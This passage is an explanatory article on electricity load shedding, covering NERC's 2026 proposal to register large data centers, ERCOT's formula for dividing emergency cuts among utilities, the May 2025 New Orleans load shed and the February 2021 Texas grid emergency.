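NERC is trying to add large data centers to the registry. In a notice of August 19, NERC (2026) proposed two new types of registered company: the Computational Load Owner, which owns and maintains a site, and the Computational Load Operator, which runs it. One company could be both, or they could be separate, as when a landlord owns a building that a cloud company runs.

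The proposal had already narrowed since the spring. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy, compared the two versions with the Texas rule.

| | Minimum size | Minimum voltage | Type of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 | 20 MW | 60 kV | Any with at least 1 MW of computing |
| NERC, August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV | Sites that primarily house computing equipment |
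| ERCOT | 75 MW | None | Any large load, including industry |

The August version excludes a steel mill with a modest server room, which might have had to register under the April version. A data center can't avoid the 50 MW threshold by splitting its supply among several connections, because the threshold applies to the total load at the site.

NERC chose a 50 MW threshold partly because of how much demand it would cover. In Brinckman's figures, data center load in the United States reaches 79,502 MW by the end of 2027, of which 41,827 MW was already active. The August criteria would cover about 86 percent of the total, compared with 80 percent under a 75 MW threshold. The other 11,300 MW or so is at smaller sites or sites on lower-voltage lines. The percentages are rough because the forecast relies partly on a commercial data set and on projects that developers may delay or cancel.

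Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* quotes a warning from NERC's working group on large loads that one 500 MW site may have a greater impact on the grid than several 100 MW sites and may need different treatment.

Registration makes the standards binding on a company. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), FERC approves the registration criteria, NERC's regional bodies identify and notify the companies that meet them, and the standards then apply to those companies. There is also a process for exceptions. Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner, said at a meeting covered by Utility Dive that registration would "start obligating large loads to adhere to reliability standards".

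This is why FERC, in its July order, asked for registration criteria as well as standards and expected both by December 31. Without the criteria, the standards would not have applied to anyone. NERC had told FERC in March that it planned to finish both by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. FERC was concerned that data centers had caused or worsened several grid disturbances, but the order does not mention load shedding.

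According to Meier, the draft standard CLO-002 would add data centers to the chain of command, below transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators. Each site's operator would need a working voice link to the grid's control rooms and a way to detect when the link failed. Site staff would have to complete training on oral instructions, and the site would have to supply the data that grid operators specify.

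Brinckman lists TOP-001, IRO-001 and COM-002 among the six standards from which CLO-002 borrows text, and says it inserts data center owners, operators and sites into existing requirements. If the final version keeps the usual exceptions, a data center will be able to refuse an instruction on the same grounds as a utility.

With CLO-002 in force, a transmission operator could call the 300 MW site directly and order it down to 180 MW, leaving its staff to decide which computers to shut off. A site that refused without valid grounds would risk a federal penalty, and the utility would still control the breaker and could cut all power to the site.

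None of this is binding yet. NERC's proposal is before FERC, as is a separate one that PJM filed in November, according to Patel. Brinckman estimated in August that FERC would approve NERC's rules in the first quarter of 2027. Until they take effect, a data center can decline a grid operator's request to use less power, unless its contract, its utility's tariff or state law requires it to comply.

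## How is the cut divided, and which circuits go dark?

When a whole region runs short of power, each utility sheds a fixed percentage of the total cut, and its own staff choose which customers lose power. The Texas Utilities Code (*Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*) requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which regulates ERCOT and the state's electric utilities, to adopt a system for dividing the cut among cooperatives, city-owned utilities and the other companies that own power lines. The system must reflect each one's past peak demand in each season.

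### Each utility's share

ERCOT works out a transmission operator's share like this:

share = operator's demand at the system peak ÷ total ERCOT demand at the system peak

The peak is the 15-minute interval in which the whole grid used the most power. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026), which prints the current rule and a pending change to it, describes two calculations a year, one using the June to September peak for hot-weather emergencies and one using the December to February peak for cold-weather emergencies. An operator's demand includes that of every local utility it represents. ERCOT alone decides which table fits the weather, names it when ordering a cut, and uses it until the event ends.

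A utility's share of the cut can change with the season. Where most homes heat with electricity, a utility may account for a larger share of the winter peak than of the summer peak, and it then has to cut more in a freeze than in a heat wave.

In 2021 the percentages were in ERCOT's operating guide. ERCOT now posts them on its website, and this year's summer table took effect on April 1 (*Posting of Summer Load Shed Tables*, 2026). Here are four operators' shares from July 2021, as listed in ERCOT's *Existing Load Shed Process* (2021), with the amount each would have had to cut under an order for 10,000 MW.

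| Transmission operator | Share in July 2021 | Part of a 10,000 MW order |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Texas Central | 8.23% | 823 MW |
| Brazos Electric Power Cooperative | 5.11% | 511 MW |
| Bryan Texas Utilities | 0.51% | 51 MW |
| Brownsville Public Utilities Board | 0.36% | 36 MW |

Oncor and CenterPoint have larger shares than any of these because they serve the two biggest metropolitan areas on the grid, Dallas-Fort Worth and Houston respectively.

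Shares drift from year to year as some areas grow faster than others. A later filing at the Public Utility Commission of Texas, based on demand in 2021, put AEP Texas Central at 8.41 percent. On that figure, an order for 10,000 MW would have required it to shed

10,000 MW × 0.0841 = 841 MW

which is about 105 feeders if each carries 8 MW.

The percentage is based on a past peak and does not reflect conditions on the day. If ice has already brought down a tenth of a utility's lines, the utility must still cut the same number of megawatts from the lines that are working.

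ERCOT rarely needs to shed 10,000 MW at once. Under ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), its operators order firm load shedding in blocks of 100 MW during an EEA 3. They do this to hold frequency at or above 59.91 Hz and to restore 1,500 MW of fast-acting reserve within 30 minutes. At its 2021 share, Brownsville would have to cut 0.36 MW for each block. A single feeder usually carries many times that, so a small utility will often cut more than its share.

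### How a utility picks its feeders

ERCOT's role is limited to the percentage. According to the filing at the PUCT, it has no authority over which feeders go dark. A customer who wants protection applies to the local utility, and ERCOT's *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024) says ERCOT takes no part in that process.

A utility can build its list of feeders to shut off by starting with all of them and removing the ones it wants to keep on. ERCOT mentions hospitals, police and fire stations, nursing homes, and important water, wastewater and gas facilities as critical customers. These generally get priority for keeping power, but ERCOT warns that they too may lose it if the cut is deep or long enough.

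Because one breaker serves a whole feeder, protecting a hospital also protects everyone else on its feeder. A house on that feeder may keep its power through the entire emergency while a house one street away loses power every few hours. Each exempted feeder also leaves fewer to share the outages.

The feeders with UFLS relays come off next. In Texas, these feeders must cover at least 25 percent of a transmission operator's load. In a survey of these relays, ERCOT (2026) asked operators about an optional set that trips small amounts of load if frequency stays at 59.5 Hz for 90, 120 or 150 seconds. The optional relays are for a case that the ordinary ones would miss, in which frequency stops falling but stays too low.

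A feeder without a remotely controlled breaker may also be on the list, but it is a poor choice for rotation because a crew would have to go to the substation each time the feeder's outage began or ended.

Texas is now adding the newest EOP-011 provisions, which cover gas facilities and overlapping circuits, to its own rules in time for the provisions' April 2027 deadline. ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents companies in the Texas market, voted unanimously in July 2026 to recommend the pending change in the *TAC Report*. The change, like EOP-011, would leave each transmission operator to define which gas facilities count.

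### Customers with their own substation

A refinery or a large data center may take its power straight from the high-voltage network through its own substation. It isn't on a neighborhood feeder, so rotating outages among those feeders don't cut its power.

The demand of a data center connected to transmission lines still counts in the formula, which uses all the load that an operator's utilities serve. Suppose an operator has 3,000 MW of demand on a 60,000 MW grid. Its share is 5 percent, so it must shed 500 MW of a 10,000 MW order. If a 1,000 MW data center then connects to its transmission lines, the operator has 4,000 MW out of 61,000 MW. Its share rises to about 6.6 percent, and it must shed 656 MW. If the data center stays on, the extra 156 MW has to be cut from homes and shops on the feeders.

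ERCOT has begun to treat some very large customers separately. One pending change would exclude customers who volunteer for early curtailment from the calculation that divides the cut, and a Texas law subjects other large sites to curtailment under separate rules.

The formula doesn't stop a utility from cutting off a customer of this kind to meet its share, and nobody else would lose power. A single 300 MW site would cover nearly half of the 656 MW. But such a site is poorly suited to rotating outages, because an industrial process may need hours or days to restart after a 30-minute outage.

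### The arithmetic of rotation

How long each customer stays off depends on how much load the utility has left to rotate. Here is an invented utility:

| | Demand |
|---|---|
| All customers | 10,000 MW |
| On circuits with critical customers | 4,000 MW |
| Kept for UFLS relays | 2,500 MW |
| Left to rotate | 3,500 MW |

Suppose its share of a shortage is 700 MW. It can divide the 3,500 MW into five groups of 700 MW and switch off one group at a time. If each turn lasts 30 minutes, a full round takes 150 minutes, and every group is off for 30 of them. In general,

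fraction of time without power = megawatts ordered ÷ megawatts available to rotate

which here is 700 ÷ 3,500, or 20 percent. For a shortage that lasts all day, that adds up to 4.8 hours without power for each customer in the rotation and none for anybody else.

The burden grows quickly with the order, because 35 percent of the utility's load has to absorb all of it.

| Order | Part of total demand | Groups off at once | Minutes off in every 150 |
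|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | 7% | 1 of 5 | 30 |
| 1,400 MW | 14% | 2 of 5 | 60 |
| 2,100 MW | 21% | 3 of 5 | 90 |
| 2,800 MW | 28% | 4 of 5 | 120 |
| 3,500 MW | 35% | 5 of 5 | 150 |

At 3,500 MW, every unprotected customer is off, so the utility can't rotate the outages without cutting power to customers it meant to protect. This is how "rotating" outages in Texas turned into days without power for some people in February 2021.

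Changing the length of the turns doesn't change the share of time customers spend without power. According to ERCOT's 2024 account, smaller Texas operators tend to aim for turns of 10 to 30 minutes and larger ones for 60 minutes or more. With hour-long turns, the customers in the 700 MW case would be off for 60 minutes in every 300, which is still 20 percent. Shorter turns keep houses from getting as cold or as hot, but they require more switching.

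Rotation also gets harder the longer it goes on. When power returns after an hour without heat on a freezing night, every heater on a feeder comes on together, and the feeder draws more power than it did before the outage, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. In a hypothetical case where a 700 MW group comes back at 900 MW, switching off another 700 MW group leaves the utility 200 MW short of the required cut.

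If the order is for 4,000 MW, the invented utility in the example has to take 500 MW from its protected circuits. The *Nodal Operating Guides* let a Texas operator start with any relay circuits it holds beyond the required 25 percent, if it judges that conditions warrant this. The utility in the example has exactly 25 percent, so it has no surplus. Once an operator has used up its manual list and any surplus, it may go below 25 percent by switching off circuits from certain relay stages, including those set to trip at 58.7 and 58.5 Hz. These stages would be the last to act as frequency fell from 60 Hz, so using them leaves the earliest stages of the automatic defense in place, though it weakens the defense as a whole.

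Texas uses the limit on rotation as a planning target. A rule in the Texas Administrative Code requires that the expected worst hour of load shedding stay below the number of megawatts utilities can safely rotate, with a tolerance of 1 percent. ERCOT must file that number every December. To calculate it, ERCOT (2025) asked each transmission operator how much load it could put into a rotation and how much of that it could safely switch off at any one time, assuming a one-hour event at a winter load of 77,338 MW. The invented utility's first answer would be 3,500 MW. Its second would have to be lower, but the questionnaire doesn't define "safely" and leaves each operator to explain its assumptions.

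The target guides decisions about how many power plants and reserves Texas needs, but it does not cap what ERCOT may order in an emergency. ERCOT's *Reliability Standard 2025-2026 Magnitude* (2025) told the operators that ERCOT would not use their answers to check compliance.

### When only some places will do

Fixed shares make sense when the whole grid is short, but not when one line is overloaded.

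Power spreads over every available path, so cutting demand in one place reduces the flow on the overloaded line by only a fraction of that cut, called the distribution factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a line needs 300 MW of relief. At a town just beyond the line, each megawatt of load shed takes 0.6 MW off it, so cutting 500 MW there is enough. At a city farther away, the factor is 0.05, so the operator would have to cut 6,000 MW. Dividing the cut across the state by peak demand would black out a great many people and barely relieve the line.

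ERCOT's share tables apply to load shedding in an EEA 3. *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) separately authorizes ERCOT's operators to act, up to and including shedding firm load, when a line or other part of the network exceeds its operating limits.

Louisiana had local emergencies of this kind in 2025. In April, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, ordered load shedding in the Shreveport area, in the northwest of the state. In May, MISO ordered load shedding in New Orleans.

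### New Orleans, May 25, 2025

Southeast Louisiana is a load pocket, an area with heavy demand and limited lines to bring power in. By the Sunday of Memorial Day weekend, storm damage had kept a 500 kV line out of service since March. MISO's slide presentation *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* lists eight generating units with unplanned outages totaling 3,867 MW, and another 1,100 MW unavailable from units that could run only at reduced output. About 2,600 MW more was out for planned maintenance, according to BIZ Magazine.

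Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reports that a MISO executive told the New Orleans City Council there was enough power elsewhere in the region, but MISO couldn't get it to the city.

Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes in detail what followed. Entergy owns the two utilities that serve New Orleans and much of the surrounding area. Three days earlier, it had proposed switching some lines to send power around the bottleneck, and MISO had agreed. At 12:56 p.m. on May 25, MISO said on a call that the switching would relieve the problem entirely.

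At 4:20 p.m. MISO instead ordered Entergy to shed 500 MW "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas until further notice". Entergy called back five minutes later to ask about the switching plan, and MISO said it would not work. As Entergy later understood it, MISO's models showed a voltage problem. Entergy's own models, which covered a smaller part of the grid, still indicated that the plan would make load shedding unnecessary. Entergy shed the load anyway, as NERC's standards require.

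Its transmission control room relayed the order word for word to the distribution control room, whose dispatchers started opening feeders at 4:33. But another utility, Cleco, controlled the load in Slidell, and the dispatchers' load-shedding software did not have 500 MW of feeders available. By 4:39 they had shed 75 MW. At that pace, shedding 500 MW would have taken 40 minutes.

The transmission control room told them to stop and began opening breakers on the high-voltage network. This was much faster, but opening a breaker at that level can cut off an entire substation, including feeders that would have stayed on under a careful list. At 4:53, the overload that MISO's models predicted would follow another line failure dropped below 125 percent of the emergency rating. Above that level, MISO treats such an overload as a threat to the wider grid.

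Entergy reported shedding 458 MW, with 209 MW at its New Orleans utility and 249 MW at its Louisiana utility. Cleco also cut power to some of its customers. The American Public Power Association put MISO's total request at about 600 MW, and Axios reported that around 100,000 customers lost power. Entergy began restoring power at 6:03 p.m. and finished at 10:41 p.m., a little over six hours after the first feeder opened.

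### What the reviews found

Entergy reviewed its own actions and concluded that its staff had acted reasonably and would do the same again in the same circumstances. The company was more critical of itself in public at the time, conceding in *A message to customers in South Louisiana* that it had not carried out the outage satisfactorily.

The review blames the failure to cut feeder by feeder on several things, most of them outside Entergy:

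- MISO left very little time to carry out the order.
- The order was vague about where to cut.
- MISO had not declared an EEA or issued the milder warning it calls "conservative operations".
- NERC and its regional bodies had already found that the industry needed clearer guidance on how to handle this type of limit.

The complaint about time is partly justified. Grid operators normally identify the network's most dangerous limits in advance so that utilities can prepare a plan for each one, but none had been identified on Entergy's network. MISO designates a "temporary" limit in real time, when its models show that one more failure would load a line beyond 125 percent of its emergency rating. A utility therefore learns of the limit at about the time it has to act. But 500 MW is not an enormous cut for a metropolitan area, and Entergy was responsible for having too few feeders in the software.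 It had redesigned its load-shedding tools after the February 2021 storm, when MISO ordered cuts across its whole southern region, but according to the review, Entergy's procedures still needed work for a local emergency like this one.

MISO said on the day that high temperatures had pushed demand above expectations, but Entergy says that temperatures were close to the forecast and that forecast errors played no part. Entergy attributes the cut to the power plants that were offline. It accepts that two of its own, the Waterford 3 nuclear plant and the Ninemile 4 gas unit, could have prevented or reduced the cut if they had not been down for maintenance. It partly blames a MISO rule that penalizes a plant for being out more than 31 days in one season unless its owner buys replacement capacity. To avoid that cost, utilities schedule long outages across the boundary between two seasons, so Entergy's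 maintenance now more often runs later into the spring or summer.

The lack of public warning also drew criticism. Utilities had known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain, according to Axios, but residents found out when their air conditioning stopped. Entergy and MISO promised earlier warnings.

Skrmetta, a Louisiana regulator, asked why MISO had not cut industrial customers who get a discount for agreeing to interruptions, according to BIZ Magazine. "Why am I giving them those discounts?" he said. Part of the reason may be that interrupting factories outside the load pocket would have done little for New Orleans. His question is fair for factories inside the pocket, because cutting them first would have spared some customers who had never agreed to lose power.

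MISO's instructions had historically named the specific grid equipment to use in a load shed, and Entergy complained that this order did not. An order that named a single large customer's substation would therefore look much like any other order to relieve an overloaded line.

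## What happened in Texas in February 2021?

On the evening of Sunday, February 14, 2021, Texans used more electricity than on any previous winter evening, and the ERCOT grid met the demand. A little over five hours later, ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers, and it kept some load off for almost three days. The most detailed account is the final report of the FERC and NERC inquiry, which differs in small ways from the timeline ERCOT released in the first weeks.

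### From a record peak to the first order

At 9:21 that Sunday morning, ERCOT told the PUCT that it might have to declare an energy emergency later that day. The evening peak passed without one, and at 9:58 p.m. ERCOT withdrew its warning of a reserve shortage. Over roughly the next three hours, the grid lost about 6,000 MW of generation as power plants failed, more than half of it because of freezing.

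ERCOT's alert levels were based on its fast reserve, meaning the extra output that running generators could supply almost at once if frequency dropped, plus the demand that certain customers could shed just as quickly. If this reserve fell below 2,300 MW and ERCOT did not expect it to recover within 30 minutes, the rules called for EEA 1. The thresholds for EEA 2 and EEA 3 were 1,750 MW and 1,430 MW.

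The reserve fell below 2,300 MW at 12:09 a.m., and ERCOT declared EEA 1 six minutes later. It called on customers who had contracted to cut demand by 847 MW at 30 minutes' notice. Plants kept failing, mostly in small increments. Between 12:35 and 12:54, five more units tripped or lost output, removing 428 MW. At 1:07, with frequency still below 59.91 Hz, ERCOT declared EEA 2, and four minutes later it told large customers with fast relays to switch off.

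Demand fell by 423 MW, and frequency was back in its normal range by 1:16. But those customers had been part of the reserve, and a factory that has already switched off can't switch off again when the next plant fails. By 1:18 the reserve was down to 1,377 MW. At 1:20 ERCOT declared EEA 3 and ordered its first 1,000 MW of firm load shedding. (The final report also gives 1:15 in one place, but its minute-by-minute chronology has 1:20.)

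Frequency at that moment was 59.944 Hz, barely outside the normal range. ERCOT was cutting power to customers to rebuild a reserve it badly needed. At 1:18, the loss of a 133 MW unit had lowered the Texas grid's frequency by about 0.03 Hz. Two minutes later a 23 MW unit failed, and the frequency fell about two thirds faster per megawatt lost than it had after the first loss.

The plants had run out of spare output. Their governors had already opened the valves in response to the low frequency, so each time another plant failed, only a cut in demand could make up for the lost output. The grid still had enough inertia. Its stored kinetic energy never dropped below 254,000 MW·s during the emergency, about two and a half times ERCOT's operating minimum.

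### The fall below 59.4 Hz

The first cut briefly brought frequency back to 60 Hz at 1:26. Between 1:35 and 1:49 the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation, and ERCOT ordered larger cuts as it tried to bring demand back down to supply.

| Time, February 15 | New order | Total ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
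| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Rising toward 60 Hz |

At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started the nine-minute timers on power plants' protective relays. Those relays covered about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the generation then running.

Frequency was lowest at 1:54. FERC and NERC put the minimum at 59.304 Hz, while Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) gives 59.302 Hz, based on ERCOT's first timeline. Both figures are just above 59.3 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins. A few relays still dropped 276 MW because the frequency was so close to their setting.

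So for more than four minutes the grid's frequency stayed in a narrow range where the generators' timers were running but automatic shedding had barely begun. Recovery depended on people making and answering calls. The optional relays that ERCOT asked utilities about in 2026 are meant for this sort of case.

Frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz at 1:55, after four minutes and 23 seconds below that level. ERCOT issued its 3,500 MW order in that same minute, too late for dispatchers to have shed much load in response, so the 1:50 order probably accounts for most of the recovery. Another seven units tripped or ramped down between 1:57 and 2:01, a loss of 1,165 MW, but by then utilities were shedding load faster than the cold was reducing supply. Frequency passed 60 Hz at 2:02. At 2:30, with more than 3,000 MW of fast reserve available, ERCOT let utilities restore 1,500 MW.

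### How close was a blackout?

ERCOT officials said afterward that the grid had been four minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. The figure is nine minutes minus the time frequency had spent below 59.4 Hz. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, his written answers to Congress as ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021) described it as the time operators had left to correct the frequency. It is therefore the time until a large group of generators could have tripped, and nobody can be sure what would have happened next.

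Rough arithmetic suggests the danger was real. The automatic relays covered about 25 percent of load, or some 15,400 MW at 1:54. If all 17,000 MW of generation had tripped, the relays would have shed slightly too little load to offset the loss, even with every stage activated. Demand also drops somewhat as motors slow, which might have closed the gap. Magness doubted that the relays would have saved a system under that much stress. FERC and NERC warned that automatic shedding could itself have pushed voltage or frequency too high and tripped more plants. They said only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread.

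Estimates of how long such a blackout would have lasted vary just as widely. Magness wrote of several days to several weeks. In Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CenterPoint Energy* (2021), a control-room director at the Houston utility spoke of 26 million people without power for a month or more. Both men were defending decisions that had left people in the cold, and a month may be too pessimistic. But even Magness's low estimate would have left every customer in the ERCOT region without grid power for several days, in temperatures that were already killing people.

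### How quickly the utilities obeyed

ERCOT's readings of total demand show that its orders took time to work. Demand was 62,690 MW at 1:45 and still 61,583 MW ten minutes later, although ERCOT had ordered 4,000 MW of cuts in the meantime. It then dropped quickly, to 58,197 MW at 2:02 and 54,775 MW at 2:09. By 2:15, ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts in total, and demand was 10,745 MW lower than an hour before.

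Relays and voluntary cuts contributed to the drop, so the match doesn't prove that every utility cut its full share. But together the utilities delivered what ERCOT had asked for within about 15 minutes of its last order. They did so in the middle of the night, in a winter when ERCOT had skipped its load-shedding drills because of the pandemic.

The lag of several minutes helps explain why the frequency fell so far. At 1:45 ERCOT ordered 1,000 MW of load shedding, after plants had lost more than 1,500 MW in the preceding ten minutes. In hindsight that order was too small, because no larger order could take effect before the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. The operators couldn't have known how many more plants were about to fail, and FERC and NERC concluded that ERCOT, SPP and MISO had used their emergency measures correctly.

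### What the totals count

More plants failed on Monday, February 15, as demand for heating stayed high. By about 7 p.m., ERCOT's cuts had reached 20,000 MW, about twice what it had ordered overnight. In the 2011 freeze, the previous case of winter load shedding in Texas, operators across the whole Southwest cut about 5,400 MW at the worst point.

The numbers that people quote for the storm measure different things.

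| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20,000 MW | The most firm load that ERCOT had ordered off at one time |
| Over 70 hours | From the first order at 1:20 a.m. on February 15 to the instruction to restore all remaining load at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 |
| More than 4.5 million | People in Texas who lost power at some point, some of them because ice had damaged local lines |
| 34,000 MW | Average generation unavailable in ERCOT from the morning of February 15 to midday on February 17, measured against what each plant could have produced in that season and weather |
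| 52,037 MW | Generation unavailable at the worst hour, 8 a.m. on February 16, measured by the manufacturers' ratings |
| At least 210 | Deaths in Texas, according to a press count from July 2021 |

The gap between the two generation figures comes largely from wind and solar. A 100 MW wind farm that would have produced 20 MW in that weather adds 100 MW to a total based on ratings and 20 MW to one based on expected output. S&P Global (2021) reported an earlier version of the higher number, 52,277 MW, as capacity "forced offline". But about 7,650 MW of the revised total was already out when ERCOT issued its first cold-weather notice on February 8, some of it for planned maintenance. The 34,000 MW figure is a better measure of how much power Texas lacked, and it equals nearly half of the record demand on Sunday evening.

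Some households had no power for up to four days. FERC and NERC connect most of the deaths to the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions worsened by the cold. The count of 210 deaths is a minimum, and it doesn't separate people whose utility cut their power on ERCOT's orders from people whose lines came down. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion.

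### Smaller cuts next door

SPP and MISO, Texas's neighbors on the Eastern Interconnection, got through the same cold with far shorter cuts. SPP shed 610 MW for about an hour on February 15 and 2,718 MW, in two equal steps, for about three hours the next morning. MISO cut 700 MW in its southern region for a little over two hours on the evening of February 16, and at other times cut as much as 1,400 MW to relieve overloaded lines in western Louisiana and east Texas. Both operators could import power from places with milder weather, and the combined flow from the east peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. SPP's cuts came when MISO had to restrict those imports to protect its own lines. ERCOT's ties to other grids could bring in at most 1,220 MW. The inquiry's total of 23,418 MW adds the peak cuts in ERCOT (20,000 MW), SPP (2,718 MW) and MISO (700 MW), which happened at different times, and excludes MISO's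 cuts for overloaded lines.

### Why the outages did not rotate

Oncor, the largest utility in the Dallas-Fort Worth area, planned to give customers 15 minutes of power followed by 30 minutes without. Its chief executive, Allen Nye, told the Texas Senate that this proved impossible, according to CBS News' *At Texas Capitol Hearing, Oncor CEO Explains Whose Lights Stayed On*. About 1.3 million Oncor customers lost power, roughly 140,000 of them because ice had damaged its lines. About 40 percent of its customers kept their power because they shared a feeder with a facility such as a hospital or 911 call center.

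The statewide numbers show why Oncor's plan couldn't work. On a cycle of 15 minutes on and 30 off, each customer is without power two thirds of the time. ERCOT needed about 28 percent of load off at the peak, so utilities would have had to rotate outages through 42 percent of load. They also had to reserve 25 percent for automatic relays. That left 33 percent for all feeders with critical customers, and Oncor was protecting about 40 percent of its customers. The comparison is rough, because the 40 percent counts customers rather than load and some of the protected feeders may also have had relays, but the plan had very little margin.

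FERC and NERC found that utilities had designed their manual plans for much smaller cuts. In 2011, for example, ERCOT made Austin Energy, the city-owned utility, shed 158 MW for six hours. In 2021 the utility had to shed more than 700 MW for three days, its general manager, Jackie Sargent, told city council members (Austin Monitor, 2021). A federal filing in Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021) lists 724 MW and 219,306 customers for Travis County, where Austin is.

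Once Austin Energy had switched off all of those circuits, the only ones still on served hospitals, public safety and other critical customers, so the same people stayed without power. At about 2 a.m. on Monday, the utility had told around 200,000 customers that they were part of a rolling blackout. Later that day, Sargent said they might have no power until some time on Tuesday, according to another report by the Austin Monitor. One council member's home had no power from Monday to Thursday. Neighborhoods on "critical" circuits never lost power, according to the local public radio station, KUT (2021).

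CenterPoint had a different problem in Houston. It could swap some feeders, but only slowly. For each feeder that controllers turned back on, they had to find another with about the same load to turn off, since restoring 6 MW while cutting 5 would have reduced ERCOT's reserve. They did this by hand for three groups of circuits, with three desks coordinating so that the total always complied with ERCOT's order. During the storm, staff built databases to find matching feeders faster. CenterPoint's directors told Public Utilities Fortnightly that a review had shown the company met all of ERCOT's orders. Dispatchers can fully meet an order set in megawatts without giving every household a turn with power.

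Utilities also kept expecting the shortage to end, and a utility that expects power within the hour has less reason to start a difficult rotation. Nye described staying up all night waiting for generation that ERCOT had said was about to return but never did. The slides attached to Magness's answers support Nye's account. Total lost generation looked fairly steady from Monday to Wednesday, but plants were constantly coming back and failing again, which made it hard to forecast when the emergency would end.

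Some utilities met their share of the manual cuts partly by using circuits meant for automatic shedding. Texas RE's *Update on Winter 2021 Event* (2021) describes these circuits as a backup source for manual cuts. Using them spread the burden slightly but weakened the automatic defense during the emergency. ERCOT's fast reserve was below the EEA 3 threshold of 1,430 MW for a total of about seven hours over the three days.

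As part of the remedy, Austin Energy began dividing its circuits into smaller ones after the storm, using switches that can, for example, split 100 homes into two groups of 50, according to KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut* (2021).

A utility can rotate outages more easily if it splits a circuit that is protected because it serves a hospital. The hospital keeps its power, and the houses around it join the pool of load that can be shed. Splitting a circuit already on the shedding list only makes the cut more precise. Consumer advocates in Austin asked for small circuits for critical facilities. The City of Austin has since said that Austin Energy is enlarging the pool of load it can shed manually. CenterPoint Energy's *CEHE Load Shed Document*, a notice to customers, still warns that in an extreme emergency the company may be unable to rotate outages.

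Because operators switched off whole feeders, which customers kept power also had little to do with need. Nye told the senators that his own house had kept its power although it was nowhere near critical infrastructure. He called his company and had it cut off, and his neighbors lost their power too. Oncor's staff could therefore cut off a particular address on request during the emergency, but only by cutting off everyone else on the same feeder.

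Some important services lost power despite the priority lists. In San Antonio, water pumping stations shut down for lack of electricity, and the city's water system couldn't supply most locations, according to a city committee's review posted by CPS Energy, the local electric utility. Denton, north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps. More than 14 million people in Texas cities including Houston, Austin and San Antonio had to boil their water because of burst pipes and low pressure.

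### Gas fields without power

Some of the feeders that utilities switched off served gas wells and processing plants, so load shedding reduced the fuel supply to power plants when Texas was already short of generation. Most of the gas producers and processors that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any utility's list of critical customers. Oncor had 35 gas facilities on its list before the storm. Gas companies began calling after the outages started, and Nye said Oncor added 168 more facilities during the event, restored their power immediately and kept it on. Oncor could evidently find and restore a specific customer's circuit during the emergency, but it hadn't known that these facilities were critical until the companies called.

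It is uncertain how much this feedback deepened the crisis. Gas production in Texas was about 70 percent below the January average at its lowest point. FERC and NERC give two figures, 21.5 and 23.5 percent, for the share of the production decline in the affected region that loss of electricity caused over the whole event. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) uses the lower figure. Both figures include sites that lost power because ice or wind had brought down a line, and the inquiry couldn't separate those from the sites that utilities had switched off.

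The timing suggests that load shedding worsened a gas shortage that the cold had already started. Of the gas-fired power plants that ran into fuel problems, 60 percent had done so by the end of February 14, before ERCOT ordered any power cuts. In the 24 hours to 9 a.m. on February 15, mostly before the first order, loss of power already accounted for about 18 percent of the fall in gas production. On February 17, the worst day for gas, it accounted for just under 22 percent. The total loss was larger by then, so outages were reducing production by more than before, but freezing remained the bigger cause.

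ERCOT was so short of power that even a modest loss of fuel mattered. The missing lists also harmed the rotation. The Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* reports that five former Texas utility commissioners, who studied the failure with a Texas charity, concluded that not having information about gas sites helped cause the utilities' plans to fail. This may have happened partly because each time a utility restored power to an unlisted gas site, it would have had to cut the same number of megawatts on another feeder, when few feeders were left to cut.

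Officials blamed one another for the gap. Christi Craddick, chair of the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, said that ERCOT hadn't understood that power plants needed a continuous flow of gas. Magness disagreed, writing that ERCOT had always known gas was essential but didn't choose which customers to disconnect, and that gas companies bore "the sole responsibility" for applying for critical status.

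Each of them had a partial defense. ERCOT had no say in which circuits were cut, but according to FERC and NERC, that was also why it hadn't foreseen that its orders would cut off gas sites and so reduce its own fuel supply. The gas companies had an excuse that Magness left out. Until March 2021, the application form for critical status excluded "field services", which FERC and NERC thought could have discouraged producers from applying.

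Texas rewrote the form within weeks to cover production, processing and pipelines. In June 2021 the state passed Senate Bill 3, which required its electricity and gas regulators to write joint rules for designating critical gas facilities. Under the law, only a gas facility that has prepared to operate in a weather emergency can get the designation. Without that condition, utilities would be saving scarce power for wells that were going to freeze anyway. NERC later added gas provisions to EOP-011.

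## When can a Texas data center be disconnected?

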